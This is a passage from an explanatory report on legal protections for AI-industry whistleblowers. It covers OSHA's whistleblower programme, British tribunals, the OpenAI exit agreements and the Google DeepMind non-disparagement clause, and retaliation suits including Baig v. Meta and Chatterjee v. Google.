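The inspector general's September 2010 report gives reason to doubt the assumption, made in the calculations so far, that OSHA decides correctly. The report covered investigations under section 11(c), Sarbanes-Oxley and a law for truck drivers, about 80% of which missed at least one of eight essential elements of the investigative process. OSHA found merit in 2% of the cases, 21% settled, and the remaining 77% were dismissed or withdrawn.

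An investigation that misses a step can still reach the right result, but retaliation cases depend on why a manager acted, and a colleague whom nobody interviewed may have heard the reason. Even small error rates matter because dismissals are much more common than merit findings. If OSHA wrongly dismissed 1 in 20 of the 58 claims in the earlier calculation, it would have missed about three cases of retaliation, more than the two it found.

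The inspector general reviewed the programme again in 2015 and found that OSHA had improved but that some investigations were still incomplete or late. OSHA's budget history shows that its whistleblower staff fell from the equivalent of 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2025, although another table in the same document gives 141 for 2025, so the fall may have been smaller or later. OSHA nevertheless cut its backlog of the oldest cases by 24% in fiscal 2025, with the help of two special teams. For fiscal 2026 it planned to complete 2,574 cases, about a fifth fewer than the year before.

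The department now wants to divide this staff. Under its budget request for fiscal 2027, OSHA would keep 76 of the 114 posts and continue to enforce section 11(c). The other 38 posts and the 24 other statutes that OSHA enforces, including Sarbanes-Oxley, would move to a new Office of Civil Rights. OSHA argues that those statutes, which generate about 30% of its complaints, have slowed its workplace safety cases.

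The split of posts roughly matches the split of complaints, so neither office would obviously start with more complaints per post. But the new office would also take over duties unrelated to whistleblowing, including rules on how federal contractors treat veterans and disabled people. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* reported worries about how well this would work.

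Conn Maciel Carey also points out that nobody has explained what would happen to a complaint under both section 11(c) and another statute. This could easily affect AI staff. A robotics engineer at a listed company might report that a machine was dangerous to her colleagues and that the company had misled investors about it. If she were then dismissed, two investigators in different offices could examine the dismissal using different tests of causation.

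### Claims in British employment tribunals

A researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters who suffered retaliation would go to an employment tribunal, a specialist court for workplace disputes. The Employment Rights Act 1996 would give her an advantage over her American colleagues, because it protects certain reports that someone's health or safety is in danger even when no law has been broken. But no agency would investigate for her, so she would have to gather and present the evidence herself or pay a lawyer to do it.

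Before filing a tribunal claim, a worker in Britain normally has to notify Acas, the state conciliation service, which offers to help the two sides reach a deal. If they settle at this stage, the case does not appear in counts of tribunal claims because no claim was filed. Acas can continue to conciliate after a claim is filed, but it does not decide who is right. Settlement terms are usually confidential.

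The Ministry of Justice publishes tribunal outcomes by type of claim. "Conciliated" means the parties settled through Acas, and "withdrawn" means the claimant gave up or settled in some other way. A tribunal can also strike out a claim, ending it without a full hearing, for instance because it has no reasonable prospect of success. The remaining claims are won or lost at a hearing. Most whistleblowing claims have typically been conciliated or withdrawn, and only a small minority have won at a hearing, so the British pattern broadly resembles the American one.

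The success rate again depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all claims or only from those that reach a hearing. Suppose, using invented figures, that out of 100 claims, 70 are settled or withdrawn, the tribunal strikes out 10, and 20 go to a hearing, where claimants win 5. The success rate is 5% of claims but 25% of hearings. Neither rate is comparable with OSHA's merit rate, because a tribunal that upholds a claim has heard both sides' witnesses and made a binding decision, while OSHA has only found reasonable cause.

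Many British whistleblowing claims began as ordinary dismissal disputes. Unfair dismissal claims have traditionally required two years' service and had a cap on compensation. Whistleblowing claims have neither restriction, so lawyers have good reason to add one when they can, even if it is the weaker part of the case. A settlement ends both claims together, so the statistics cannot show which one the employer paid to settle.

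British tribunals are more open about the cases they decide. They have published their judgments online since 2017, so anyone can read why a claimant won or lost. When a claim settles, they publish at most a short judgment recording that the claimant withdrew it.

### From OSHA to court: Baig v. Meta

OSHA's tables count a case as ended when the employee moves it to federal court, known as a kick-out, though for the employee this may be closer to the beginning. Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, complained to OSHA about his employer, Meta, and later took his complaint to a federal court in California. His concern was user data, not AI, so he doesn't belong in a count of AI safety staff. But Meta is a major, publicly traded AI developer, and its AI engineers would have to rely on the same law he did, Sarbanes-Oxley.

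According to *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025), Baig alleges that a 2021 test of WhatsApp's defences showed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could take it without leaving a trace. He says he told senior managers in October 2022 that this and five other failures violated a Federal Trade Commission privacy order and might amount to securities fraud. He alleges that Meta then retaliated against him for two years, partly by lowering his performance ratings. Meta denies retaliating.

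Meta fired him in February 2025, giving poor performance as the reason. According to the lawsuit, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), this was less than two months after he told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had gone to the SEC, and one month after he told the company about his OSHA complaint.

The timing looks bad for Meta, but if Baig's ratings had already fallen before he contacted the SEC, Meta can argue that he would have lost his job anyway. Baig answers that the low ratings were punishment for his earlier warnings to managers. That answer helps him much more if the law protected those warnings, and the court had to consider first whether it did.

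He sued in September 2025, about eight months after he told Meta of his OSHA complaint, which was past the 180-day wait for a kick-out. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit in March 2026. She ruled that he had not alleged enough facts to show that he had reported violations of SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules, or to support the elements of securities or wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). She also found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls (Kim, *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, 2026). The dismissal was without prejudice, so he could rewrite his complaint and try again.

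By September 2026, part of Baig's retaliation suit against Meta had survived. Berg (2026), in *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*, reported a ruling that Baig had plausibly alleged that his reports of Meta breaking SEC rules were protected activity. His reports of six serious security failures came within Sarbanes-Oxley only once he connected the failures to the rules that protect investors.

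In October, Meta asked the court to dismiss the fourth version of Baig's complaint permanently. According to *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* (Eslinger, 2026), Meta argued that Baig was repeating theories the court had already rejected and still hadn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports. This defence suits large companies, where an employee may complain to one executive and lose her job because of another.

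On 27 November 2026, the court ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim brought by Baig, WhatsApp's former security head. It found he had plausibly alleged that they knew about or suspected his reports that Meta had misled investors about its privacy programme, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Twenty-one months after Meta fired Baig, no court has tested his evidence or Meta's explanation, and the two sides could still settle before one does.

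## Exit agreements at OpenAI and confidentiality terms at Google

Counts of retaliation claims leave out people who have given up the right to bring one. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to give up their claims and never criticise the company again. In October 2026, some of Google DeepMind's British staff found a lifetime ban on criticism in their contracts.

A hiring agreement, a severance agreement, or the settlement of a claim can each keep an AI employee quiet. People often call all three "NDAs", but the law lets a company forbid different things in each.

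### What OpenAI asked people to sign

OpenAI employees received much of their pay as equity that vested, or became theirs, in stages. Tech workers tend to think of vested equity as salary they have already received. According to documents that Vox obtained in May 2024, a letter to departing OpenAI staff required them to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

An employee who signed gave up her legal claims against OpenAI and promised not to disparage it. She also promised to keep the agreement secret "now and forever", according to extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post. If she broke these promises, she would owe OpenAI any damages it suffered. She couldn't explain why she was keeping quiet, because admitting that the agreement existed would also breach it.

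She got nothing new in return. Under the exit papers, OpenAI's side of the bargain was to let her keep vested equity she already owned. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, and a court might well have decided that this didn't count. One former employee who had signed later took legal advice and came to think the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

Few people had time to get that advice before signing. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative refused. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

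One man refused to sign the first version and sought a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him that he would be excluded from future tender offers if he didn't sign. Tender offers are sales that a private company arranges so that current and former staff can turn equity into cash. OpenAI had no listed shares, so someone excluded from every tender offer would still own their units but might be unable to sell them for years.

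OpenAI could cite the founding documents of the entity that held its equity. These contained the 60-day rule. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company" and choose who could take part in a tender offer. An employee who got OpenAI to drop one of these threats would still have faced the others.

### Why Kokotajlo refused

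Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In a forum thread started by the user simeon_c, he explained that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in future, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI continued after he left. By refusing the exit papers, he kept the right to give his opinion of the company, but he still could not reveal confidential information he had learned there.

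That may be worth more than it looks, even at $2 million. The statement "I resigned because I no longer trust these people to handle this technology" gives away no trade secret, but the public learns a good deal from it when a former employee makes it. A non-disparagement clause would stop him from saying it, while a confidentiality clause wouldn't obviously do so.

For other people the clause probably mattered less. The former employee who took legal advice wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. Confidentiality agreements, the informal ways AI companies can make life harder for critics, and a wish to be seen as a neutral expert seemed to be stronger reasons for researchers to hold back. Signing had some effect, mainly because this person wanted a reputation for keeping promises. This is one account from someone willing to post it publicly, so we can't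 infer from it how quieter signers felt. But it suggests that releasing people from a non-disparagement clause won't by itself get them to talk.

### What OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

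Vox then published documents that made this hard to accept. Altman had signed the founding documents in April 2023, and Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Altman may have been telling the truth, since executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. That explanation is less likely to apply to Kwon, because the letter stated the condition in one plain sentence.

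Altman's statement about clawbacks could also be accurate without being very reassuring. Barring someone from selling her equity takes nothing away on paper.

On 22 May OpenAI said that it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed its exit papers, and that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from the standard version. It also said it was releasing former employees from those clauses unless the promise was mutual. Senior people are more likely to negotiate a mutual clause, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee, so the exception may have left some of the best-informed former employees bound.

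OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. It did not promise to let people sell if they had refused to sign an exit agreement or criticised the company.

Some of the release emails told former staff that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Someone who had worked there in 2017, before employees had equity, received a narrower release that covered only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. This person noticed that the promise to keep the agreement secret still applied, so saying "OpenAI has released me" might itself be a breach. OpenAI gave permission to speak only after the former employee wrote back to ask for it. Another recipient pointed out that the original agreement required both sides to sign any change, which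 made the legal force of an email uncertain.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed, five of whom had by then publicly reported being released. The 500 came from an incomplete list of former staff, and several names were removed after those people said they had never signed. The count of five is also an unreliable guide to how many people OpenAI released, since anyone who received the narrow email had a reason to stay silent about it.

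### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's changes didn't settle whether the old agreements had been legal. On 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the chair of the SEC, in a letter sent on their behalf, to act against the company, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter referred to a formal complaint the SEC had already received.

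The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, under which "no person may take any action to impede an individual" from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts. The rule also applies to privately held companies, and the SEC has used it against some of them.

A violation of this rule is much easier to prove than retaliation because the wording of the contract can be enough. Nobody has to show that OpenAI punished anyone, or that a particular employee would otherwise have reported something. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law.

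*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from KKC, a law firm that makes its money representing whistleblowers, stated without qualification that the contracts were illegal. No regulator or court has publicly agreed with that claim.

In a letter to Altman a month later, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. Employees will often decide not to report their employer if they must first ask its permission.

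The outcome of the SEC complaint, if there is one, is not public. The agency has announced no charges against OpenAI over these agreements. But it usually says nothing when it closes an investigation without charges, so it may have dropped the matter or may still be working on it.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

OpenAI put its ban on criticism in the agreements people signed when they left, while Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, put its ban in agreements people signed while they still worked there.

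Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, signed a confidentiality agreement in 2024. He says that he objected to one of its clauses in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work, and on 21 October he published the clause on X. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and that it made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

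On the same day, the BBC broadcast the story of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had left the company over its work with the American and Israeli militaries. She told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, but she criticised it anyway. "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak," she said of working there, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

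Her interview prompted colleagues in Britain to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and several posted a "1984" emoji. Two current employees spoke anonymously to The Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. One said the public "deserves to know" about a technology changing this fast, and that people often learned of its harms only when insiders spoke out, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

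On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires so that the ban on disparagement ended when they left. New hires apparently still can't disparage the company while they work there. The employees had asked Google to change existing contracts, but it did not say whether it would.

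An assurance of this kind gives a former researcher some protection. It would embarrass Google to sue her after telling its whole staff that it wouldn't, and an English court might hold the company to the assurance if she had relied on it. But she would have to go to court to find out, and a later management could change its mind. Google would lose very little by amending the contracts if it does not intend to enforce the clause.

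### Section 43J, and why a void term still works

British law already limits what the clause can do. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer void "in so far as" it would stop her making a protected disclosure. The company can't get round this by leaving the exception out of the contract or having her sign a separate agreement.

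The words "in so far as" mean that only part of the ban is void, and the rest may still be enforceable. A protected disclosure must convey information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. It must also go to the right recipient. The requirements are easiest to meet if she tells her employer. She can go to the press, but only under stricter conditions, including that doing so was reasonable in all the circumstances.

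Section 43J would probably protect a DeepMind researcher who told a regulator about test results showing that a model could help poison a water supply. It may not protect Liguori for saying that Google's military work made her ashamed, because that is an opinion and reveals no particular failure. Yet non-disparagement clauses are meant to prevent this kind of remark.

Most people who want to speak will fall between those two cases and have to guess whether the clause binds them. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the clause is void as applied to her article, and that she would lose £200,000 in damages and legal costs if she is wrong. Publishing then has an expected cost to her of £20,000, and she gains nothing personally. She may well keep quiet without Google even sending her a letter.

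One of the DeepMind employees said more bluntly, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That goes further than the evidence, since no public document shows why Google used this clause, and companies copy old clauses into new contracts without thinking about them. But the effect on staff is similar whether or not Google meant to intimidate them. The simplest remedy is to put the exception in the contract, where an employee can read it without hiring a lawyer.

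### Doe v. Google

Google's American contracts did contain such an exception, and it helped the company in court. In December 2016 an employee, using the name John Doe, sued Google in San Francisco over its confidentiality rules. He used a Californian law that lets workers sue for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, and two other plaintiffs later joined him.

Their main target was the agreement Google required new employees to sign. It defined confidential information as anything relating to Google's business "that is not generally known", and barred employees from using or disclosing it for the benefit of anyone but Google, during or after their employment. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion* (2022), issued in January, ruled that this amounted to a non-compete clause, which California forbids. An engineer who could never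 use what she had learned at Google would have trouble working anywhere else in her field.

The plaintiffs also argued that Google's rules stopped staff from reporting violations to the government. The judge refused to rule for them without a trial. The judge decided only that they had not shown the documents to be unlawful on their face, so the ruling was not a victory for Google. An exception in Section 13 of the hiring agreement mattered to the decision because it described communication with government agencies, including the SEC, as "Protected Activity", and the plaintiffs did not rebut this point convincingly.

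They had also objected to a training course called "You Said What?!". One slide told employees not to share confidential information with anyone outside Google, and spelled the word out as "A-N-Y-O-N-E". Another told them to avoid writing that Google had acted "illegally" or "negligently". In one exercise, a fictional employee worries that a product called the gStroller is unsafe and drafts an email to his manager. Trainees learn that he should cut the lines about lawsuits and personal negligence.

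The judge thought that the exercise showed the opposite of a ban on whistleblowing, since the employee still sends his warning and the legal department calls him to discuss it. The exercise does let employees raise concerns, but whistleblower laws often protect a report only if the employee believed that something unlawful was happening, and the employee's emails may be the best evidence of that belief. The former Google researcher who used the word "fraud" in internal emails later benefited from having written it, whereas an employee who had followed this training would have left the word out.

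Google settled the case in December 2023 for $27 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The plaintiffs were suing on the state's behalf, so a judge had to review and approve the deal, and its terms are public. If Doe had brought only his own retaliation claim, Google could have paid him under a confidential contract that no judge reviewed. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Google's rules had unlawfully discouraged whistleblowing.

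### What each contract can forbid

California limits all three kinds of contract, but not in the same way:

| | Hiring agreement | Severance agreement | Settlement of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee usually gets | The job | Money on leaving | Money for dropping the claim |
| What the company can forbid | Revealing trade secrets and other confidential information | The same, plus criticism that doesn't disclose unlawful acts | Revealing the sum, and often the facts of a safety dispute |
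| What it cannot forbid | Reporting violations to government or managers; discussing pay and working conditions; working for a competitor | Reporting violations to government; disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace | Reporting violations to government; disclosing the facts of a harassment or discrimination claim that she has filed |

OpenAI's exit agreements belong in the middle column, although they offered no new money. They were not settlements in the usual sense, because most signers had no known dispute with the company. Kirsch's agreement and the one in Doe v. Google belong in the first column, even though Doe v. Google ended in a settlement.

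Several of these limits come from the Silenced No More Act, which took effect in California in January 2022. Under the Act, an employer can't require someone, as a condition of her job, to sign away her right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. A severance agreement can't take away that right either, and if it restricts what she may say about the workplace, it must include a written exception for unlawful acts. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have included five business days, so it may have been just long enough.

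The Act grew out of concern about harassment and discrimination, and its rules on settlements still reflect this. Once an employee has filed a harassment or discrimination claim with a court or agency, a settlement can't stop her from talking about the facts, though it can keep the sum secret. The same rule covers retaliation for reporting harassment or discrimination, but not for reporting a dangerous AI model.

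An AI engineer who was fired and then settled a safety claim with the company could still argue that the settlement must leave her free to disclose unlawful acts. The Act's severance rule covers any agreement related to an employee's departure, and it exempts negotiated settlements only when they resolve claims under the state's discrimination law. The company would probably answer that a model's effect on people outside the company is not an act "in the workplace".

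The argument would in any case help her only if she reasonably believed the conduct was unlawful. If the company released a dangerous model without breaking any rule, the Act would not stop it from buying her silence about both the test results and her dismissal. A DeepMind researcher in London who settled the same dispute would be better off, because section 43J covers both employment contracts and agreements to drop a legal claim, and British law protects some reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking.

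## Chatterjee v. Google: a retaliation suit over an AI research paper

A lawsuit, unlike an early settlement, puts at least the employee's side of a dispute on record. Satrajit Chatterjee, whom Google fired in March 2022, gave his side in a *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). He swore under penalty of perjury that the parts he knew first-hand were true. On other points, including why his superiors decided to fire him, he alleged what he believed. As far as public reports show, no court has tested his allegations.

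### The chip-design claim

Google hired Chatterjee in 2018 as a senior engineering manager. He had a doctorate in chip-design automation and had worked at Intel. A core part of his job was to judge the commercial potential of Morpheus, a research project that used reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward) to decide where a chip's large components should go. In April 2020 the project's researchers posted a paper claiming that their method could match or beat human experts' layouts in under six hours, a task that otherwise took weeks.

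Chatterjee's team ran its own tests that summer and found that Morpheus had no clear advantage over commercial tools. It reported that the project's earlier comparison had been unfair because the researchers had tuned Morpheus for each chip design but left the commercial tools on their default settings. More than a third of one tool's runs had failed, and the researchers had counted those as wins for Morpheus. In October the team found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, reliably did better than Morpheus. In a follow-up study in March 2021, the two methods were about equal on most designs, though annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones.

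Both sides seem to rely on the same comparison of 20 designs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a defense of the paper by three of its co-authors, describes a blind study in which their method beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Chatterjee told Dean, then head of Google's research division, that Morpheus had come first on only 13 of the 20 designs and had needed eight variants of the method to do even that. The counts are consistent with each other, and the dispute is over whether wins by eight variants should be credited to a single method.

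### From a disputed result to a dismissal

An exaggerated paper is not usually illegal, but Chatterjee thought this one amounted to fraud because Google was negotiating a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with a chip-design software company. He feared the software company would sign because it believed in a breakthrough Google didn't have. He also thought the paper's claims could mislead shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, and that they broke promises about scientific standards that Google had made to investors.

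In October 2020 Chatterjee told three senior colleagues that Google could face fraud charges if it kept telling business partners that its method was superior. He sent a memo to senior managers in November, and in the emails that followed he wrote of "potential fraud with a 3rd party". One executive, Eli Collins, replied that he saw no cheating, but did see "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner. Chatterjee believes he was that researcher.

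Five months later, after Google had investigated a complaint about Chatterjee's conduct, Collins gave him a written warning. It said he had made "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" in an unprofessional manner. It also lowered his performance rating, tied his pay to the lower rating and ruled out a promotion that year.

*Nature* published a version of the chip paper in June 2021, and Chatterjee emailed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, four days later. He then helped write a paper presenting the contrary results. A colleague who had worked on the tests told Chatterjee that he feared retaliation from his own managers. Chatterjee alleges that Google later denied the colleague a promotion for spending time on the paper.

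On 23 March 2022 an internal committee refused to allow publication of the paper. Chatterjee replied that he would take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board, and Google fired him. His complaint says he was fired on 23 May, which must be a mistake because he had already sued on 6 May. Bloomberg News reported that he was fired in March.

The timing supports Chatterjee's claim that Google fired him to stop him from contacting the board. But he had already written to Pichai the previous summer and kept his job for another nine months, so Google could argue that it had little reason to fear another message.

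### Google's account

Google told The New York Times that it had terminated Chatterjee "with cause", according to PYMNTS's *Google fires another AI researcher*. In June 2022 it submitted sworn declarations to the court, which Goldie and colleagues quote. An employee-relations investigator said Chatterjee had told her he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". The head of the committee said that the experiments in the rejected paper did not support its conclusions, and that others had independently reproduced Google's results.

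By this account, Google fired a manager who repeatedly accused colleagues of fraud and could not support the accusation. Chatterjee denies telling the investigator that he had no evidence, and says the investigator never asked about the substance of his concerns.

Chatterjee had evidence that the paper overstated its results, but fraud also requires an intent to deceive, and his evidence of that is thinner. He relies on an email in which Goldie suggested telling the software company that Google did not want to turn Morpheus into a product. She wrote that the company would then assume Morpheus didn't compare very favourably, and that this might be enough to end the discussion. Chatterjee alleges that the email shows Google deliberately withholding information, but Goldie could equally have been suggesting a face-saving way to pass on a disappointing result.

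Scientists still disagree about the paper. *Nature* investigated it, and Goldie and colleagues say that one of the journal's editors concluded in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the addendum *Nature* then published resolved none of the major concerns. Neither side is neutral, since Goldie and colleagues wrote the original paper and say that Markov co-wrote the rejected paper. A group at the University of California San Diego found that important parts of the method still lacked confirmation (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023).

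Chatterjee could win his lawsuit even if Google's paper was sound. The legal question is what he had good reason to believe when he made his reports, and *Nature* reached its conclusion two years after Google fired him.

### What sections 1102.5 and 1102.6 require

Chatterjee sued under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, as two other dismissed engineers, Gruendel and Kim, later did. The section protects employees who report information to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or the government, if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of the law.

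The statute covers reports that are part of an employee's job, so Google could not defend itself by pointing out that it paid Chatterjee to test Morpheus. It also forbids an employer to punish an employee because it believes he may report something, which would cover firing Chatterjee to keep him from going to the board. Finally, it protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, and Chatterjee says he refused when he objected to giving the software company a misleading account of the tests.

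The statute also bans company rules that prevent protected reports. Chatterjee argues that his written warning for using the word "fraud", which can bring an employee under the law's protection, amounted to such a rule. He says the warning led him to avoid the word at a meeting in February 2022, and he believes Google then investigated him for supposedly using it.

Section 1102.6 sets out what each side has to prove. California added it in 2003, in response to the same scandals that led to Sarbanes-Oxley, but courts disagreed for years about whether to use it. The state's Supreme Court settled the question in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022) in January 2022, two months before Google fired Chatterjee.

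Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint in colours no customer had asked for, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG fired him some months later, citing poor performance, and he had often missed his sales targets.

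A federal trial court applied an older test, under which the employer offers a legitimate reason for its decision and the employee must show that the reason is a pretext. Lawson could not show that, so he lost without a trial. When he appealed, the federal appeals court asked California's Supreme Court which test was correct. The justices unanimously chose the one in section 1102.6, which is nearly identical to the contributing-factor test in Sarbanes-Oxley. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

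An employee with poor sales can therefore win even if her sales really did concern her employer, unless the employer proves it would have fired her for them alone. PPG warned that too many meritless claims would go to trial, and the court answered that this was a matter for the legislature. It did not decide whether PPG had retaliated against Lawson.

Chatterjee seems well placed under this test, because Google's written warning cited his fraud claims. Google would also have trouble showing an "independent" reason, because firing him for accusing colleagues of fraud is hard to separate from firing him for reporting fraud. It could point instead to the warning's claim that he called Morpheus a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies. Google would then have to prove that it would have fired a manager with good reviews over remarks like these.

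Google's best defence is probably that Chatterjee's reports were not protected. If he had no reasonable cause to believe that anyone was breaking the law, he loses and neither step matters. A jury would have to decide whether test results, a pending deal and some awkward emails were enough to make a sensible person suspect fraud.

### What the July 2023 ruling decided

Google had already won the dismissal of some claims when it asked the court to throw out the remaining two before they reached a jury. One was the claim under section 1102.5, and the other was a common-law claim that the firing violated public policy. Google called the dispute "a disagreement between scientists" and therefore an internal matter.

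Judge Frederick Chung rejected the request in a tentative ruling on 19 July, Bloomberg News reported. He wrote that Google assumed internal personnel matters and reports of unlawful conduct were "always mutually exclusive". He found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal. Google could still contest the ruling at a hearing the next day, but the ruling apparently stood, since Markov (2023) writes in *The False Dawn* that the suit "moved ahead" in August.

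Chung did not find that Google had retaliated, or that anyone had committed fraud. As in Baig's case against Meta, he had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true. Chatterjee would have had to get through several more stages to win:

| Stage | What the court decides | What it considers |
|---|---|---|
| Request to dismiss | Would the alleged facts, if true, break the law? | The complaint |
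| Summary judgment | Could a reasonable jury find for him? | Emails, the warning and sworn statements from both sides |
| Trial, first step | Did his reports probably contribute to the firing? | All the evidence, including cross-examination |
| Trial, second step | Has Google clearly shown that it would have fired him anyway? | The same evidence, with the burden on Google |

He is known to have passed only the first.

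### How the case ended

No public report of a verdict or settlement in Chatterjee's name has come to light. The only sign that the case ended is a Google settlement that AIWI describes without naming the employee. When Goldie and colleagues cited the court file in November 2024 to defend their work, they mentioned no ruling in Google's favour. Such a ruling would have helped their defence, so Google probably hadn't won by then. The case most likely ended in a settlement, but this is unconfirmed.

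Anyone can search the Santa Clara County court's files online. The file for case 22CV398683 should show whether the suit is still open, but probably not the terms of any settlement.

Chatterjee's case is one of the easiest of its kind to follow because it involved a famous company and a public scientific dispute, but the news coverage is mostly about the firing and the 2023 ruling. Nobody publishes a list of claims under section 1102.5, and OSHA's figures exclude them because they arise under state law. To count those brought by AI staff, a researcher would need to know who had sued and in which court, then check each file for years. A tally based on news reports would miss most cases that ended quietly and make lawsuits look more successful than they are, because news outlets report that a lawsuit is moving ahead but usually don't report a notice of dismissal.

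### Why misrepresentation fits the law better than danger

Chatterjee could name several state and federal fraud statutes that he thought Google was breaking, even though nobody was likely to die if its chip layouts were worse than advertised. The engineer with the bioweapon result might not find any statute to name.

Chatterjee's report concerned a statement Google had already made. A manager could check Dean's slide, which claimed that Morpheus outperformed the strongest commercial tool, against the test results. The report also identified a potential victim, with a $120 million contract at stake. The engineer, by contrast, is making a forecast. She might reasonably think there is a 2% chance that the model will help someone carry out an attack, which would be a very good reason not to release it. But the attack probably won't happen, no test can confirm her estimate, and releasing the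 model may be legal whatever the probability is.

Even Chatterjee could turn his scientific complaint into a legal one only because it involved a business deal and shareholders. If a privately held start-up with no customers had published the same paper, he would have had much more trouble naming a law it had broken.

The part of his argument most useful to safety staff is that breaking a published promise can defraud investors, because AI developers publish many promises about safety. But the phrase Chatterjee relied on, "high standards of scientific excellence", is vague, and courts often treat such language as puffery that no investor would rely on. A promise to run a particular test before every release would be much easier to enforce. Bloomberg News's account of the 2023 ruling does not mention this argument, so it remains largely untested.

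## Gruendel v. Figure AI and Kim v. xAI: two suits by dismissed engineers

Robert Gruendel and Devin Kim warned that their employers' products could injure or kill people, whereas Chatterjee's dispute with Google was about a research paper and a business deal. Both men lost their jobs in September 2025 and sued under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the statute Chatterjee used. It protects reports of lawbreaking, so each man has to show that his safety warning also reported a legal violation. This is fairly easy for Gruendel because the people at risk were his colleagues, but it will be harder for Kim. Their accounts are allegations, and no court is known to have tested them.

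### Gruendel's warnings at Figure AI

Figure AI builds humanoid robots for factories and, eventually, homes. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that Gruendel became its head of product safety after more than 20 years as a robot safety engineer. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* gives his side of the dispute, based on the complaint.

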